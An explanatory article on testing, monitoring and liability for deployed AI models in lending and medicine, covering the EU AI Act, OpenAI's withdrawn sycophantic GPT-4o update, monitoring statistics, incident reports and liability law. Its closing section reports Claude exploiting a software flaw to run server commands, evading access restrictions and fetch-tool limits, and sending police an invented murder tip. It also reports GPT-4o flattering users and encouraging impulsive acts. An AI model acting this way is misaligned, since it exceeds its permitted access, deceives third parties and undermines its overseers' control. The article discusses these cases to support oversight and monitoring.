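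These rules will have little practical effect for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't formally cover Article 43, but until the requirements apply there is nothing to check in a new assessment.

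The law also gives firms a reason not to change old models. Most high-risk systems already in use when the Act's requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender with an ageing credit model could avoid the new obligations by not redesigning it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Many firms no longer make this choice alone, because they build products on another company's model. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the provider may retrain such a model, and so change how a medical product behaves, without the hospital doing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

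OpenAI's approach was closest to periodic updating. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

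The update's results on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision. The update would also have passed under a change plan with the same tests.

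The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

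This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new score from that of the other changes. The events still support the article's emphasis on monitoring, since use after release exposed what the tests had missed. But few firms could react as fast as OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users and an earlier version ready to restore. A lender would discover a bad update much later, and restoring the old model would not undo loans already made.

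## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Testing a model before release helps lenders and hospitals find faults before they lead to loans that can't be taken back or missed diagnoses that can't be undone. Some faults appear only once people are using the model, so somebody has to keep checking the results and know which would be bad enough to act on.

### Testing on the people the model will serve

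A test result shows how a product performed on the people in the test. Babic and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic device tested on white men aged 35 to 49 living in New York. A doctor who knows this can guess that the device may do worse for young Black women in California, but most makers of devices on the American market did not disclose such details.

A buyer with its own records can check whether its patients or customers resemble the people in the maker's data. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for managing medical models, compared 34 measurements from patients in two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the method flagged every batch from the second hospital as different and none from the first. It was much less reliable with batches of 25, so a small clinic may not have enough records. Even when the comparison shows that patients differ,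 the model may still work well on them.

A test needs enough people from each group. If a firm draws 1,000 customers at random and 5% belong to a minority, it tests the model on only 50 minority customers. A measured accuracy of 90% for that group then has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With 400 minority customers, the margin shrinks to about three points, so the firm should include more of them than a random draw would.

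### Testing with the people who will use it

A model that does well on the right patients can still perform worse than expected when staff start using it. Gerke and colleagues illustrate their system view with an example from the FDA's 2019 proposal. A program monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and alerts the doctor when the patient is about to become unstable. After its maker retrains it, the program catches the same share of emergencies with the same rate of false alarms, but it alerts the doctor 15 minutes earlier.

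Staff who answer an alarm that has been updated to sound 15 minutes earlier may find a patient who still seems well, and after enough of these visits they may stop trusting it. Suppose the old and new versions both sound the alarm for 80 of 100 emergencies. If staff act on 90% of the old alarms and 65% of the new ones, they help 72 patients with the old version and 52 with the new. The earlier warning might make up for that by making treatment more effective. Gerke and colleagues don't predict which version would do better, but argue that nobody can know without testing how people react.

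A regulator may approve a program on the understanding that doctors can overrule it, but doctors will rarely do so if an insurer pays only for what the program recommends. A bank could similarly discourage loan officers from overruling a credit score by asking them to justify each case in writing. In either case, a test in which staff overrule the model freely would be a poor guide to what happens after release.

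Gerke and colleagues also cite software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In the early 2000s, the American agency that runs Medicare gave doctors a financial incentive to use such software. A later study found that doctors did no better with it, and in some ways did worse, because of how they interacted with it.

Newer software has done better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. The older result is therefore no reason to expect radiologists to work badly with today's software. The trial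 supports testing in real use, because it measured how radiologists and software performed together.

A firm can run a smaller test of the same kind, for example by giving the model to staff in some randomly chosen branches and comparing their results with those of the other branches. Gerke and colleagues also suggest varying how much freedom users have to depart from the model's advice. Training can reduce differences between users. The FDA required the maker of IDx-DR, a program that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes, to teach users how to take good images.

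### Assigning responsibility

The Federal Reserve guidance of 2026 recommends that banks name the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development to monitoring. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the group that builds a model and the group that validates it. Internal auditors check whether others are doing this work properly and generally don't repeat it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should explain the model's limits to those concerned and consider restricting its use.

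Many firms buy their models, and the seller may keep the code and training data secret. The guidance still recommends that banks monitor such models and compare their predictions with outcomes. A lender can do this without the code because it knows what the model predicted and who repaid. But it usually can't repair the model itself, so the contract should state who will and how quickly.

The system view adds the task of tracking how staff use the model, which departments can easily leave to one another. Data scientists may monitor the model's accuracy while managers monitor the staff, and neither group notices that the staff have stopped following the model. Gerke and colleagues recommend reviewing usage statistics for changes in how people make decisions. A firm could give one person the figures on both accuracy and usage.

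### What incident reports miss

Firms often learn of failures from complaints and incident reports. Babic and colleagues' study of American device reports shows how little such reports can reveal. They write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four types of device with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, and four individual devices cannot account for more than that. The reports are still highly concentrated, with 319 for a system for identifying microbes and 275 for a blood glucose monitor.

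Reports on AI devices also lacked basic information more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Many of the completed entries are misleading. The database lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports the deaths were unrelated to the device. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker filed this as an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

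The number of reports is a poor guide to risk. A platform for monitoring patients remotely has only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic and colleagues did not know how often people used each device, so they could not calculate failure rates. A maker with many reports may be more diligent about filing them, and doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without reporting anything.

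A single case can't show that a probability is wrong, so better forms would not solve the main problem. Suppose a device predicts an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Even if the device's probabilities were exactly right, this would happen with about one in five such patients. Babic and colleagues imagine 100 patients who all receive this prediction, only 30 of whom are ill. If the predictions were right, about 80 would be ill, and chance would rarely move that number by more than eight. The device is clearly wrong, but each of the 70 healthy patients looks like an ordinary miss, so someone has to count all 100 to see the failure.

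Babic and colleagues propose that makers report to the FDA every quarter on any significant change in the training data or conditions of use. Makers would also compare pairs of similar patients to look for instability, and could report results for different demographic groups. The authors concede that it is unclear what counts as a substantial change and that the mix of patients can change without the maker knowing. Hospitals hold much of the missing evidence, so the proposal would work better if they had to share it.

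Afdideh and colleagues accept the criticism of the database and add that American and European rules require makers to monitor their devices, but do not specify which measurements, or what levels, should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

Counting many cases takes time. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The firm wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The number of cases with known outcomes it needs is

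n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13)) / (0.90 − 0.87)]² ≈ 670

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots reflect how much the results vary by chance. At the old accuracy, the firm would expect the model to get 603 of the 670 cases right, and it would raise the alarm if the model got about 590 or fewer right.

A firm that learns 100 outcomes a month needs nearly seven months to collect the 670 cases. If each lost point of accuracy costs $20,000 a month, the decline will have cost about $400,000 by then. Large declines take far fewer cases to detect, only about 180 for a fall to 84%. Declines within small groups are harder to detect. If a group makes up a tenth of customers, collecting 670 cases from it would take more than five years.

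Testing each month's 100 cases separately doesn't help much. The test would detect the fall to 87% in only about one month in four. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

Some firms can pay to get outcomes sooner. A hospital, for example, could have specialists re-read 670 recent scans and get an answer within weeks. A lender has to wait to learn whether a new loan will default next year.

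### Deciding in advance when to repair or withdraw

Limits written down in advance are as useful for a model already in use as for a retrained version, because withdrawing a model can be expensive and a manager may be tempted to explain away a bad result. Afdideh and colleagues tested such limits on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags.

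Their rules reject any new version with a sensitivity below 65%. Clinicians must review a version if its sensitivity is below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model's 72.3%. One retrained version reached 70.2%, well above the fixed minimum but 2.1 points below the original, so it went to review.

A separate alarm monitors the version already in use. In one test with deliberately corrupted data, the new version failed and the old one set off the alarm, which left no safe version to run. A hospital in that position would have to go back to working as it did before the model, which is possible only if staff still know how. The limits were illustrative. The system's drift check detects only covariate shift, not concept drift.

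The limits also have to suit the amount of data. If a firm acted whenever a model with 90% accuracy got fewer than 88 of 100 cases right in a month, chance alone would trigger the rule about one month in five, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Unlike the American device reports, this monitoring can cover a slow loss of accuracy that has not visibly injured anyone. Article 72 does not define how large a decline is too large. Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The high-risk requirements have been postponed and do not apply yet.

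American banks have only guidance. The Federal Reserve letter that succeeded SR 11-7 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes comparing a model's predictions with outcomes and setting thresholds for performance. If results stay outside those thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. How often the bank checks depends on the model's importance and the availability of new data.

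According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, which the guidance leaves out. Agentic AI carries out tasks such as filling in forms on websites. Until the agencies issue something more specific, a bank has to rely on its general risk management for these systems.

### Liability when nobody was negligent

A model can miss a tumour even when it performs as well as its maker promised. If the doctor reasonably relied on it, and the hospital and the maker were also careful, a negligence claim by the patient will usually fail.

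A patient may also be able to claim under product liability law, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. But the patient still has to show a defect, and an error rate that the maker disclosed may not count as one. The revised EU product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too complex for the injured person to prove. It covers injuries and damage to property, but not the financial loss of someone wrongly refused a loan.

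Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, asks how to establish causation when responsibility is spread between doctors and software. New Zealand and the Nordic countries partly avoid this difficulty with schemes that compensate patients even if nobody is liable. Most countries have no such scheme, so the patient may bear the loss.

A careful firm can also break discrimination law. In the United States, an employer can be liable for a selection method that excludes one ethnic group far more often than another, even if nobody intended it. The employer can defend itself by showing that the method is job-related and necessary. Applicants may still win if they point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

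Monitoring also affects a firm's legal position. Before an alarm, the firm may be able to argue that it could not have known about a fault. If it ignores an alarm, its own records become evidence of negligence. That could tempt a firm not to monitor its models, but a court may also consider it careless to release a model and never check it.

### Claude's actions on real websites

A model can also cause harm through its actions even if its accuracy has not declined. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such cases involving Claude, the company's AI model. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites,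 some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the case. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

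The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it is also changing Claude's training.

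The false tip required no covariate shift or concept drift. The form might even have passed a check on whether the model had completed its task. A firm that uses such a system therefore needs to record its actions, including every form, payment and command, as well as measure its accuracy. The firm can also block risky actions in software, which is safer than relying on instructions that may have gaps.

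Random sampling is likely to miss rare actions. A firm that reads a random 1% of its system's sessions has only a 1% chance of finding the one that contains a false tip to the police. An automatic rule that holds every outgoing form until a person approves it would stop the tip before it was sent.
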